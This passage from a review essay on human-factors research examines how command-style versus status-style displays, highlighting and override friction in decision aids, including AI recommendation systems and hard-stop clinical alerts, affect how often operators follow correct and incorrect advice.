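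Evidence is also less useful if it reaches the screen by the same route as the command. Purvis pointed out that in digital cockpits the raw data typically have to pass through the flight director system to reach the pilot, so a single failure can remove both the data and the command. The control room operator would have the same problem if the outage list on the next monitor drew on the aid's own stale records. The list would match the recommendation, so the operator could check it conscientiously and still open breaker 7.

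### When the machine starts choosing

The pilots' results fit a broader pattern. When an aid does more of the work, people perform better while it functions and worse when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees have farther to fall. The evidence comes from a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, including Sarter and Schroeder's, that compared lower and higher degrees of automation.

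The analysts ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. On average, the degree of automation had a correlation of 0.51 with routine performance and −0.34 with performance after a breakdown. Six of the experiments compared aids that only analysed a situation with aids that also chose an action, which is the difference between a status display and a command display. For those six, the analysts reported correlations of 0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a breakdown. They concluded that people become much more vulnerable to failures once a machine starts choosing actions for them.

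The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks. Judging by the results listed for each experiment, only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, and the same three researchers ran both. A breakdown meant that the aid stopped working altogether and people had to do the task by hand. An operator in that position knows that the aid has failed, unlike one who sees a wrong recommendation on the screen. The figure also excludes Sarter and Schroeder's results with inaccurate information. The meta-analysis therefore makes it more plausible that the boundary matters, but it provides little evidence about how often people accept a wrong command.

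Most of the participants in the 18 experiments were students, and only three of the experiments used experts. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, did not find the effect among expert operators performing realistic control tasks in a full-scope simulator. Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues, three of the four of whom had worked on the meta-analysis, replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that this had not been a proper test. It is therefore still unclear how far the laboratory results apply to experienced crews in real control rooms, where many command displays would go.

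### "Risk of violence" or "call the police"

Later experiments compared the same two kinds of message from AI systems. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) gave 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts summaries of eight calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency. Participants chose whether to send medical help or the police, and were told to call the police only if they believed the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether the summary described him as African-American or Caucasian, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

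Some participants had no aid. The rest saw the output of GPT-2, an early language model that the researchers had trained further for this task. They made two versions, one of which was much more likely to suggest the police when the man was African-American or Muslim. They also presented the output in two styles. In the prescriptive style, participants read a recommendation to call for either police or medical help. In the descriptive style, they either read that the model had flagged the call for risk of violence or saw no flag.

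Under those instructions, the two styles have almost the same content. If a risk of violence is the only good reason to call the police, then a flag for violence amounts to a recommendation to call them. The effects were nevertheless very different. Imagine a participant who is equally likely to choose either service when the model has not suggested the police. The published odds ratios imply that the model's suggestion would change this person's chance of calling the police from 50% to the following:

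| What the participant sees | Clinicians | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation to call the police, unbiased model | 73% | 74% |
| Recommendation to call the police, biased model | 74% | 79% |
| Flag for violence, unbiased model | 61% | 54% |
| Flag for violence, biased model | 47% | 50% |

All four figures for recommendations differ significantly from 50%. Among the flags, only the 61% does.

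The biased recommendations also biased people's decisions. Participants without an aid were not detectably more likely to call the police for African-American or Muslim men. With the biased recommendations, clinicians' odds of calling the police were 54% higher for African-American men and 49% higher for Muslim men. Non-experts' odds were 55% and 72% higher, so clinical experience gave little protection. With the biased flags, neither clinicians nor non-experts showed a significant disparity.

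The gap between following the biased model's recommendations and following its flags is far too large to be chance. The evidence for a gap in racial disparity is weaker. Clinicians' odds ratio for African-American men was 1.54 with biased recommendations and 1.12 with biased flags, and a rough calculation from the published margins of error suggests that this difference could easily arise by chance. The corresponding difference for Muslim men, 1.49 against 0.79, is more convincing.

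Adam and colleagues conclude that the flags left people enough room to correct for the model's mistakes. That may be true of the clinicians, who gave some weight to the unbiased model's flags and none to the biased model's, though this difference is borderline. The non-experts gave little weight to either model's flags, so they seem to have ignored the aid rather than judged it. Ignoring the aid protects people from a biased model but also keeps them from benefiting from a good one. The researchers compared how participants treated different groups of callers and did not score individual decisions as right or wrong, so their results cannot show whether the flags made people better at telling good advice from bad.

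When the model did not predict a need for police, the prescriptive version recommended medical help, while the descriptive version showed nothing. Participants with the prescriptive version therefore received a recommendation on every call. Some of the difference in influence between the two versions may come from these extra recommendations rather than from the choice between describing and prescribing.

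Participants had no deadline, and the researchers excluded anyone who completed the survey in under five minutes, which would have removed some of the hastiest. People still followed the recommendation, even though they had plenty of time and could read the call summary alongside it. The recommendation may have changed what they looked for in the summary. Someone who sees a flag for violence may read the summary to find out whether the man seems violent, while someone who sees a recommendation to call the police may read it to find out whether there is any reason to disagree, and in an ambiguous case there often isn't.

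### Trauma cases with a countdown

An experiment that did impose a deadline seems to favour recommendations. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 35 surgeons, physicians and other senior clinicians from six US health systems 12 simulated cases of injured children. For each case, the clinicians had to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion and whether they needed neurosurgery. A recorded voice reported the injury, vital signs and examination findings over about a minute and a half, and a countdown gave the clinicians until 30 seconds after the recording ended to decide.

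In three of the cases, the clinicians had no aid. In another three, a display collected the findings as the voice reported them and highlighted the abnormal ones. In the remaining six, the same display also showed risk estimates and recommendations after the recording ended. The AI was simulated, and nine of the 12 recommendations that each clinician could see were correct.

With information and recommendations, the odds of a correct decision were 1.80 times as high as with no aid. With information alone they were 1.26 times as high, which was not a significant improvement. These results don't establish that adding recommendations helped, because the difference between the two displays was not significant either (odds ratio 1.44, 95% confidence interval 0.96 to 2.14). Compared with information alone, recommendations may have more than doubled the odds of a correct decision or made no difference.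 Each clinician saw only three cases with information alone and six with recommendations, which made a benefit from information alone harder to detect.

The type of aid made no detectable difference to how quickly the clinicians answered. Command displays apparently didn't save time here, which is one argument for using them, because many clinicians were not waiting for the recommendation. In about a third of the decisions that came with a recommendation (134 of 408), the clinician had answered and moved on to the next case before it appeared. In many of the others, the clinician had also chosen an answer by then but could still change it. Across the whole experiment, clinicians made about half of their first choices before hearing any of the hospital's examination findings.

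The clinicians tended to keep their first answers, as did the participants in the experiment by Cao and colleagues. They switched from a wrong answer to the right one 15 times after a correct recommendation, and from a right answer to the wrong one only twice after an incorrect recommendation.

This makes it hard to see how the recommendations could have produced the whole improvement, and the accuracy figures add to the doubt. The two displays were identical until the recording ended, yet the final answers that clinicians selected during the recording were right 64% of the time when a recommendation was to follow and 55% of the time when none was. The recommendations could not have improved these answers, because clinicians chose them before seeing any advice. They could have raised the 64% slightly, because clinicians who corrected a wrong answer after seeing the recommendation no longer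 count among the early answers. But there were only about 15 such corrections, which explain perhaps two or three of the nine points. Something other than the advice must have produced some of the difference, and chance is an obvious possibility.

Mastrianni and colleagues surveyed 19 physicians before designing the displays. Seventeen wanted recommendations, and only three wanted information about how well the AI model performed, although a hurried clinician would need that information to decide whether to defer to the model. In interviews with nine physicians, some found risk levels hard to interpret, and one said of a "medium risk" label, "is it recommended, or is it not?" These interviews suggest that some clinicians may read a status display as a command, and that different clinicians may infer different commands from the same display.

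After the experiment, 18 participants said they had taken the recommendations into account and 12 said they had ignored them. Participants also worried that overriding the AI in a real hospital could cause distrust within the team or legal trouble. A surgical resident said that in real time "I may be more afraid to go against what the AI says". An online experiment has no senior surgeon watching and carries no legal risk, so it may well understate how much a recommendation would sway a junior doctor.

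### Why the results differ

| Task | Source | Aid | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing with ice | Bragg and colleagues | Simulated, right 70% of the time | None set, but the aircraft could stall | Wrong commands cost more than wrong status reports |
| Landing a bomber | Purvis | Rule-based, never wrong | None set | Adding raw data to commands barely mattered |
| Crisis calls | Adam and colleagues | Working AI, biased or unbiased | None | Recommendations swayed people more than flags |
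| Trauma cases | Mastrianni and colleagues | Simulated, right 75% of the time | Recording plus 30 seconds | No significant difference between the two displays |

Sarter and Schroeder replaced a diagnosis with a command, while Mastrianni and colleagues added recommendations to a display that kept all of its information. Someone can consistently prefer a diagnosis to a command and also prefer having both to having a diagnosis alone.

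The accuracy of the aids explains little, since the icing aid was right 70% of the time and the trauma aid 75%. The icing aid's errors did more harm. Pilots with wrong information stalled almost nine times out of ten, whereas clinicians who saw a wrong recommendation rarely abandoned a right answer because of it.

The most likely explanation for this is when people saw the recommendation, although the tasks and the people also differed in many other ways. Most of the trauma clinicians had already used the evidence to reach an answer before the recommendation appeared, whereas the pilots and the hotline participants saw the aid's answer while they were still deciding. Keeping the evidence in view doesn't explain the difference by itself, because the hotline participants had the whole call summary in front of them and biased recommendations still swayed them. The role of timing fits the earlier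 finding that hurried people tend to keep whichever answer came first, and it suggests that visible evidence protects people mainly if they have looked at it before they see the advice.

Nine pilots per group can be enough to detect an effect as large as the one in the icing experiment. The difference between the two trauma displays was smaller, and 34 clinicians (the researchers excluded one from this analysis for technical reasons) were too few to establish whether it was real. The result is compatible with a useful advantage for recommendations, so it does not prove that the choice of display makes no difference.

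None of these experiments varied both the kind of display and the time limit. Bragg and colleagues suggest that a command display may be better when pilots must respond at once, and a status display when they have longer or when a wrong action would have very serious consequences. That is a reasonable guess, but Sarter and Schroeder did not compare short and long deadlines.

Two experiments come close to testing this under time pressure, but both gave every participant a recommendation. Tatasciore and Loft combined different deadlines with different amounts of information about how an aid worked. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, non-experts chose medications with AI recommendations that appeared either before or after they had made an initial decision. Under time pressure, those who saw the recommendation first answered faster than those who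 saw it later, and about as accurately.

In the missing experiment, operators would work through the same cases with either a status display or a command display, and with either ten seconds or a minute to decide. The researchers would plant some errors. Because a status display doesn't recommend an action, they couldn't measure how often operators followed it. They would have to count how often operators took the action that the aid's error implied, whether or not the aid had recommended it.

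With ten seconds, operators with a status display might run out of time to choose an action even when the information was right, so the command display could work better. But if the command was wrong, operators might not have time to work back to the diagnosis, and the status display could then work better. A shorter deadline could therefore increase both the benefit of a right command and the harm from a wrong one, and we won't know which grows faster until someone measures both.

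## How much do wording, prominence and a single highlighted option matter?

Drivers, like pilots, respond differently to commands than to status reports. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Development of Human Factors Guidelines for Advanced Traveler Information Systems* (1997) describes an experiment in which Lee, Stone and colleagues varied the style of in-car messages, whether drivers heard or read them, and where the displays were.

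Thirty-two drivers, half of them under 30 and half over 64, sat in a real car body facing a monitor that showed a simple simulated road. A simulated aid warned of curves, ice, blocked lanes and similar events with either a command ("Reduce speed", "Merge left") or a notification ("Icy roadway", "Lane blocked by accident"). The experiment had no countdown, but the car kept moving. In one scenario, the message to merge came 925 feet before a broken-down vehicle, about 16 seconds away at the 40 mph speed limit.

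The researchers scored compliance by how soon, how fully and for how long a driver slowed down or changed lanes, with 100% for complete compliance throughout. The score is therefore not the percentage of messages that drivers obeyed. When drivers had in-car messages but few road signs, they scored 64.8% with commands and 53.2% with notifications.

Neither compliance nor any safety measure differed significantly between speech and text. Display location mattered only in combination with age. Older drivers complied more when the messages were spread over several displays, while younger drivers complied slightly more with a single display. The action the message called for had a larger effect than its format or the location of the displays.

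Lee and colleagues compared "Icy roadway", which is a status message, with "Reduce speed", which is a command. Their experiment therefore repeats the comparison from the icing simulator with drivers instead of pilots. They did not test tone alone, which would require comparing "Reduce speed" with something like "Consider reducing speed".

### Compliance and safety

Lee and colleagues also varied how many of the warnings appeared on road signs. Signs made little difference to compliance when drivers had in-car messages, but a large difference to crashes:

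| Warnings available | Compliance | Crashes per hour |
|---|---|---|
| In-car messages and road signs | 57.1% | 3.4 |
| In-car messages, few signs | 59.0% | 8.5 |
| Road signs, few in-car messages | 44.3% | 2.7 |
| Few of either | 39.0% | 2.9 |

Drivers crashed about three times as often with in-car messages and few signs as with hardly any warnings. The researchers think drivers relied on the aid and paid less attention to the road. They also considered whether the messages had simply overloaded drivers, but that fits badly with drivers crashing much less when they had the signs to read as well. Drivers were also worst at answering questions about their surroundings when they had in-car messages without signs.

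The evidence that commands themselves made driving more dangerous is fairly weak, although the researchers concluded that commands increase compliance at the expense of safety. Drivers had 8.0 crashes per hour with commands and 6.5 with notifications, a difference that was not significant. With commands, they controlled their speed less steadily and rated their own driving as less safe (72.2 out of 100, against 76.6 with notifications). Both of these differences were significant.

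The crash figures are also inconsistent. The rates for the two message styles average 7.25 per hour, while the four rates in the table above average 4.4, although both sets should cover the same drives. The report does not explain the difference.

The Federal Highway Administration report recommends reserving commands for urgent situations that need an immediate response, particularly where no road sign repeats the warning. For less important messages, it recommends notifications supported by signs. The advice about signs has better support than the advice about commands. With signs, drivers complied almost as much and crashed less than half as often, so designers may avoid most of the trade-off by giving people a second source of information.

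Wording may also matter less when a second source repeats the warnings. The published averages imply that commands raised compliance by about 6 percentage points when signs repeated the warnings, compared with 12 when few signs did. These estimates assume that message style made no difference in the two conditions with few in-car messages, as one would roughly expect.

When drivers had few signs to go by, they trusted the aid less if it gave commands, and were also less confident in their own ability to spot hazards. Greater trust therefore doesn't explain why they obeyed commands more. Lee and colleagues call this a double bind, in which drivers distrust the aid but don't feel able to manage without it. A manager should not assume that operators who follow an aid's orders trust it.

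### Slowing down for no reason

A simulator crash hurts nobody, so people might obey bad commands there that they would ignore on a real road. The Federal Highway Administration's later study, *Advanced Traveler Information Systems and Commercial Vehicle Operations* (1998), tested this in Seattle. Kantowitz, Hooey and Simsek had 24 people aged 18 to 45 drive a 30-mile route in a car with a simulated aid. Drivers believed a satellite navigation system was choosing the messages, but an experimenter in the back seat was triggering them.

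The researchers combined style and delivery into what they called message potency. High-potency messages were spoken commands, and low-potency messages were text notifications. The researchers set no deadline for obeying, but counted a driver as complying with a lane-change message only if the driver signalled within ten seconds. Drivers signalled within that time after 87% of the spoken commands and 44% of the text notifications.

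Most of the spoken lane-change messages also included the reason. Drivers heard "Change lanes. Accident in lane ahead" or read "Accident in Lane Ahead". About twice as many responded to the spoken messages, which added an instruction to the same information. The study cannot separate the effect of the command from that of the voice. The simulator results suggest that the voice added little, but each text message stayed on the screen for only five seconds, and people driving in real traffic have good reasons not to look at a screen.

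The experimenters triggered the messages at fixed points on the route, so most of the accidents and chemical spills were presumably fictitious. If so, the 87% is closer to the rate at which drivers follow wrong messages than the rate at which they follow correct ones. But the drivers couldn't have known that, and changing lanes was a sensible response to what they had heard.

The speed-limit messages are more informative, because drivers could check them against the speedometer. Everyone received these messages at the same places, whether or not they were speeding. The published percentages can be regrouped to separate drivers who needed to slow down from those who didn't:

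| Driver's speed when the message came | Slowed after a spoken command | Slowed after a text notification |
|---|---|---|
| Above the new limit | 100% | 79% |
| Already at or below the new limit | 87% | 47% |

The spoken command made drivers more likely to slow down when they needed to, but its effect was about twice as large on drivers who didn't need to. A driver who reads "Speed Limit 40 mph" can check the speedometer and carry on at 38, while one who hears "Slow down" has no number to check against. The size of the gap in the top row is uncertain because that row comes from only about a dozen messages of each kind. Some drivers would also have slowed for traffic anyway.

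An unnecessary lane change can cause a collision, whereas slowing down unnecessarily is usually harmless. The experimenter in the car reported that drivers who heard a command tended to change lanes abruptly, without carefully checking that it was safe. This was an informal observation, and the researchers did not count how often it happened. It is still worrying, because an experimenter in the front passenger seat had a second brake pedal in case a collision was imminent, and ordinary drivers don't have that backup.

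For route directions, the style of the message made almost no difference. Drivers made only two wrong turns, both after text notifications, and they signalled about as quickly after "15th Ave Ahead" (4.4 seconds) as after "Turn left on 15th Avenue" (4.6 seconds). They were following a route someone else had chosen, so they needed only the name of the next street. A status message can work as an order when the recipient has already agreed to do what it implies.

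### Where a highlight sends the eyes

A designer can also push people towards one thing by making it stand out, without wording anything as a command. An arrow or coloured frame helps people find what it marks, but they may then overlook something more important nearby.

In *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998) measured both effects. Eight military personnel and eight civilians wore glasses that simulated a helmet-mounted display and searched for tanks, soldiers and land mines in images of hilly terrain projected on three walls. For every tank and half of the mines, a simulated aid showed an arrow pointing towards the target, then a frame once the target was in view. It gave no such cue for soldiers.

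In a tenth of the searches, the terrain also contained a nuclear device, close to either a tank or a soldier. The aid never pointed to the device. The researchers told participants that reporting it took priority over everything else, and gave it more contrast with the background than the other targets. Participants found it 72% of the time when it was near a soldier and the aid gave no cue, but only 53% of the time when it was near a tank that the aid was pointing to.

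The cues were always correct, but people made more errors of omission because a cue about one thing led them to overlook others that the aid had not flagged. The control room operator could have the same trouble if the screen showed line 14 in flashing red while line 9 was also overloaded. Even if everything on the screen about line 14 were true, the operator might have found line 9 sooner on a plainer display.

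The researchers attribute the missed devices to the cue capturing people's attention, but the design also allows a simpler explanation. The cue led people to the tank quickly, and each search ended as soon as the participant reported a target, so they had less time to come across the device. Tanks and soldiers also look different, and the comparison cannot fully separate the effect of that difference from the effect of the cue. But for an operator with a list of jobs to get through, ending a search early may be just as harmful as having their attention captured by the cue.

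The benefit of the cue can be measured more clearly with the mines, because the aid pointed to half of them and the objects were otherwise the same. Participants found mines much faster with the cue, but not significantly more often. The search had no deadline, so they could nearly always find an unmarked mine by looking longer. With a short deadline, the cue would presumably also have helped them find more mines, and it would have looked more valuable. The experiment doesn't show whether a deadline would also have increased the number of missed devices.

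Participants were also less accurate at judging whether a tank or soldier was friendly or hostile when the frame appeared directly over the target than when it appeared at a fixed place on the screen. The judgment depended on which way the target was facing, and the frame may have covered the detail they needed. Yeh (2000), in *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, again found that cues drew attention away from unexpected targets.

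Eisma, Borst and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Visual Feedback*, tracked where 24 engineering students looked while deciding whether two aircraft were on course to collide. The students had ten seconds for each air traffic scene. For one group, a rule-based aid drew a diagram around one of the aircraft. A red area showed the combinations of speed and direction that would lead to a conflict, and a line showed that aircraft's current speed and direction. If the tip of the line was in the red, the aircraft were in conflict.

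| | Without the diagram | With the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts detected | 79.1% | 93.4% |
| Average time to report a conflict | 4.6 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| False alarms | 17.5% | 14.6% |
| Time spent looking at the aircraft that could carry the diagram | 29.4% | 57.1% |
| Time spent looking at the other aircraft | 25.3% | 13.2% |

Students with the diagram detected more conflicts while looking about half as much at the second aircraft. This was efficient because the diagram was always right and already took the second aircraft into account. Looking less would be a bad strategy if the diagram used an out-of-date position for that aircraft, because only the aircraft itself could reveal the error. Eisma and colleagues did not include wrong diagrams, so they could not measure how many errors the students would have missed.

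The ten-second limit may also have had little effect. Even without the diagram, students who reported a conflict did so with more than half of their time left, on average.

A prominent signal can convey a stronger message than its designer intended. In six of the safe scenes, the diagram's line passed through the red area but its tip was outside it, which correctly showed that there was no conflict. Up to 36% of the students who saw these scenes still reported one. The researchers think these students misunderstood the diagram. Red usually means danger, so they may have reacted to the colour before working out what the tip meant. This may be why the diagram did not significantly reduce false alarms.

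### An alert that changed little

In the examples so far, more forceful presentations influenced people a good deal, but they do not always have much effect. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* describes a working AI system in Copenhagen that monitored emergency calls for cardiac arrest, in which the heart stops pumping and resuscitation must start immediately. One model turned the audio into text, and a second predicted from the text whether the patient was in cardiac arrest. The system gave the dispatcher no explanation for its prediction.

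Dispatchers fail to recognise up to 25% of cardiac arrests outside hospital during the first call, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, so the system had plenty of room to help. But its alerts did not significantly improve recognition in a randomised trial by Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*. The dispatchers had no artificial countdown, but they were handling real emergencies in which every minute counted.

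The alert may have been too weak, so that dispatchers who were busy questioning a frightened caller didn't notice it or didn't take it as a reason to act. It may also have come too late, after the dispatcher had recognised the arrest or while the caller was hanging up. Or dispatchers may have noticed it in time and not believed it, perhaps partly because it came without an explanation and they couldn't tell which of the caller's words had prompted it.

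A louder or more insistent alert would help only if the original was too weak. If the alert came too late, the developers would need a model that can reach a conclusion from fewer words. If dispatchers didn't believe it, a more insistent version might annoy them, especially after a few false alarms. To find out which explanation is right, researchers could compare the time of each alert with what the dispatcher asked next. A dispatcher who responds by asking whether the patient is breathing has noticed the alert and taken it seriously enough to check. One who carries on taking down the address may have missed it or dismissed it, and researchers would have to ask the dispatcher which.

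Even a good alert might improve the overall recognition rate only slightly, because some of the benefit is lost at each step. In an invented example, dispatchers recognise 75 of every 100 cardiac arrests unaided, and the system detects 15 of the 25 they miss. If 10 of those alerts come early enough to be useful and dispatchers act on half of them, recognition rises from 75% to 80%. A trial would need about 1,100 arrests in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this improvement, so a non-significant result would not show that the alert was useless.

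The trial does show why developers cannot predict an alert's effect from the model's accuracy. Running a model on recorded calls shows how many cardiac arrests it can detect, but not how many of them a dispatcher would have missed or how the dispatcher would have responded to the alert. The Seattle drivers had little to lose by slowing down when a voice told them to, but a dispatcher who acts on an alert has to change the course of a conversation and may have to persuade a caller to start chest compressions.

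### One option or several

None of the experiments in this section compared a single recommendation with a list, but a hypothetical example shows how often operators would have to choose correctly from a list to do better with it. Suppose the control room aid's first choice is right in 80 of 100 cases, and the right action is among its top three choices in 95. An operator who sees only the first choice and always follows it is right 80 times. To do better, an operator who sees all three must pick the right action in more than 80 of those 95 cases (about 84%).

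An experienced operator might well manage that with a few minutes to compare the options, but with only ten seconds might do worse than someone who simply obeyed. The list is most useful in the 20 cases where the aid's first choice is wrong. In 15 of them, the list includes the right action, whereas an operator who sees only the first choice would have to reject it and think of the right action without help.

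If the aid ranks the options and highlights the first, an operator in a hurry may look only at that one, much as the students looked mostly at the aircraft with the diagram. The list then works as a single recommendation. Showing the three options in random order with equal prominence would make operators compare them, but it would also hide which one the aid ranks first, and that option is right far more often than the others.

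To test how much highlighting a single option matters, researchers could show operators the same first choice on its own, at the top of a ranked list, or in an unranked list, with either a short or a long deadline. They would need to include some errors where the right action is further down the list and others where it is missing. The second kind of error could be more dangerous. If the AI's outage records are out of date, all its options may be wrong for the same reason, and an operator who has carefully compared them may feel more confident than one who was simply told to open a particular breaker.

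## What happens when declining takes more work than accepting?

A required override slows down operators who have already decided to refuse a recommendation, while bold type and a loud voice can sway operators but don't add this delay. In the invented control room, an operator who wants to keep breaker 7 closed might have to click "Are you sure?", pick a reason from a menu, type an explanation, or phone a supervisor for a code. The strictest hard stops don't let the operator decline at all.

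Hospitals have long experience with these designs but use the terms loosely. *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) counts an alert as a hard stop even if a third party can override it, so screen (d), with its supervisor's code, qualifies. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* applies the term to any alert that prescribers must respond to before moving on, and that response might be a single click.

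Most of the hospital alerts discussed here come from programs with fixed rules, not AI, and none of the hospital studies imposed a deadline. A typical alert warns against an order that a clinician has just entered. The clinician accepts the alert by dropping or changing the order, and declines it by going ahead with the order.

Suppose accepting an alert takes one second and declining it takes 12. A clinician who declines 60 alerts in a shift spends 11 minutes more than one who accepts all 60. Few clinicians would knowingly withhold a drug a patient needs just to save 11 seconds. But a clinician who only slightly doubts an alert might accept it anyway, especially if it is the fiftieth of the shift.

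A 12-second step to decline matters more under a deadline, because an operator with 20 seconds to act would have eight left for thinking. If the step takes longer than the time remaining, as a phone call easily could, the operator can't decline in time. The required override then works as a hard stop, even if the manual describes it as a formality.

### A hard stop that delayed treatment

Making a recommendation slightly harder to decline may have little effect. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) compared a passive alert with one that clinicians had to answer. Both warned against combining warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with certain painkillers. The difference was not significant (odds ratio 1.22, 95% confidence interval 0.69 to 2.16), although the interval is wide enough to include a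 useful effect.

In a second randomised trial, published the same year, Brian Strom's team tested a much stronger intervention at two Philadelphia hospitals. Penn Medicine, which runs the hospitals, calls it a "nearly hard stop". Taking warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole can cause bleeding, so the system blocked orders for the combination unless the clinician used a deliberately inconvenient procedure to certify that the patient needed both drugs.

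The trial randomly divided 1,981 clinicians, nearly all of them resident physicians, into two groups. In the intervention group, clinicians saw a window stating that the system could not process the order. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, they could get past it either by phoning the pharmacist or by entering that the antibiotic was for preventing Pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly threatens people with weak immune systems. In the control group, the hospitals kept their usual practice of having a pharmacist phone the prescriber.

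The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians gave that response to 111 of 194 hard-stop alerts (57.2%), compared with 20 of 148 alerts in the control group (13.5%).

The hospitals' ethics board had at first objected to the trial because it thought the alert would so clearly help patients that withholding it from the control group would be wrong. It insisted that the researchers monitor patients for harm. The board stopped the trial early, after six months, because four patients in the intervention group who needed immediate treatment had received their drugs late (the antibiotic for two, warfarin for the other two). Penn Medicine reports that none of them came to harm.

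The People's Pharmacy, a consumer health column and a weaker source, puts the longest delay at three days and attributes it to prescribers becoming distracted. If that is right, those clinicians didn't come back to finish the order because the alert had interrupted them, not because it had persuaded them that the drug was a mistake.

The trial's main measure could not distinguish such a delay from a success, because it counted abandoning a necessary order for three days as the desired response, just as it counted dropping a dangerous one. The 57.2% therefore combines responses to right and wrong alerts, which the trial did not report separately. About 300 patients a year received both drugs at these hospitals, sometimes for good reason, as with HIV patients.

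Some clinicians who gave the desired response may also have only postponed their refusal. At Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan, an alert blocked doctors from prescribing pairs of drugs that the package inserts warned against combining. To override it, they had to phone a pharmacist for a password that changed daily and choose a reason from a menu. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015), in *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, counted 170 of these alerts in a year after merging repeats. Doctors overrode 111 of them (65.3%), whereas the Philadelphia clinicians reordered the drug after 43% of hard-stop alerts.

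The studies differed in how they counted responses, as well as in their hospitals, drugs and doctors. Some Hokkaido doctors cancelled the order, thought about it, and later asked for the password. Nasuhara and colleagues counted those cases as overrides, but the Philadelphia researchers would have counted them as desired responses if the doctor took longer than ten minutes.

The Hokkaido researchers found no recorded harm from the combinations that doctors had insisted on. This suggests that many of the overrides were reasonable, though 111 cases are too few to rule out a rare injury. The researchers could learn little from the menu of reasons for insisting, because nearly all the doctors chose "others".

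### More friction, fewer refusals

*Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed the 123,914 prescriptions that a rule-based program flagged in 2024 at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai. The program imposed three levels of friction on doctors.

| What a doctor had to do to keep the prescription | Prescriptions flagged | Share stopped |
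|---|---|---|
| Nothing (reminder) | 52,146 | 1.0% |
| Give a reason (warning) | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Revise it, with no way to decline (mandatory) | 3,427 | 96.9% |

The differences are very large, but friction did not cause all of them. The hospital had set alerts about doubtful doses and quantities mostly at the warning level, and had downgraded alerts about doubtful reasons for prescribing a drug to reminders. Doctors might have ignored those alerts at any level. The 96.9% figure is also close to true by definition, since doctors were not supposed to be able to issue these prescriptions without revising them.

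Warnings about one nasal spray show how much a warning's content matters. The ordering software filled in an adult dose by default, even for young children. After pharmacists corrected the checking rule in April, the program caught this error about 2,000 times a month, and 85% of those prescriptions did not go out. If all of them were at the warning level, the program stopped only about 43% of the other prescriptions at that level. Keeping a prescription took the same work in both cases, so the amount of work cannot explain the gap. Doctors presumably had no wish to defend an adult dose they had left on a child's prescription.

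The program was also supposed to have a pharmacist review the doctor's reason. If a pharmacist was online, the reason went to them, but the prescription went out if they didn't respond within 30 seconds. Treating silence as approval weakens this check. Only 1,384 of the flagged prescriptions reached a pharmacist, and 295 of those went out because the pharmacist didn't respond in time.

The broader evidence also favours hard stops, at least for changing what clinicians do. The review by Powers and colleagues, described in TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*, covered 32 studies, including four that compared hard stops with soft stops, which users can override by giving a reason. Three of the four found hard stops more effective. But none of the four compared how often the two led to adverse events, so the review provides much more evidence on the benefits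 of hard stops than on their harms.

Some clinicians also found ways around the extra work. In one of the studies, a hard stop required them to document the purpose of chemotherapy in a note template, and they avoided the template. In another, the researchers suspected that users were entering false data to stay below the alert's threshold. In a third, many doctors took the fastest route through a compulsory pain assessment, even when it produced contradictory records. The next clinician may rely on a false entry, which makes it worse than an honest refusal.

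Five Henry Ford hospitals in Michigan blocked certain urine cultures for patients with catheters, and clinicians could override the block only with approval from the medical director of infection prevention. Catheter-associated infections fell by 86%, according to *EMR 'hard stop' reduces CAUTI rates*, from AONL, an organisation of nurse leaders. Cultures can pick up harmless bacteria, so the block probably prevented some false diagnoses and unnecessary antibiotics. But hospitals identify these infections through urine cultures and will record fewer if clinicians order fewer cultures, so recorded infections may have fallen more than real ones.

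*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025), a review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing. It also describes a case in which surgical infections rose after an alert was introduced to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery.

### When refusing becomes a habit

Frequent alerts can have the opposite effect, because people learn to dismiss them without reading them, even when an alert is meant as an order. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes alert fatigue as people ignoring or overriding alerts after receiving excessive or irrelevant ones, whether or not a particular alert matters.

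Override rates are high. One review that Nasuhara and colleagues cite put them at 49% to 96% for drug interaction alerts. For other kinds of alert, *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) counted 3.7 million that interrupted staff at the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital system, in six months. Eleven of about 1,500 different alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Staff overrode those eleven about 95% of the time and the rest 75% of the time.

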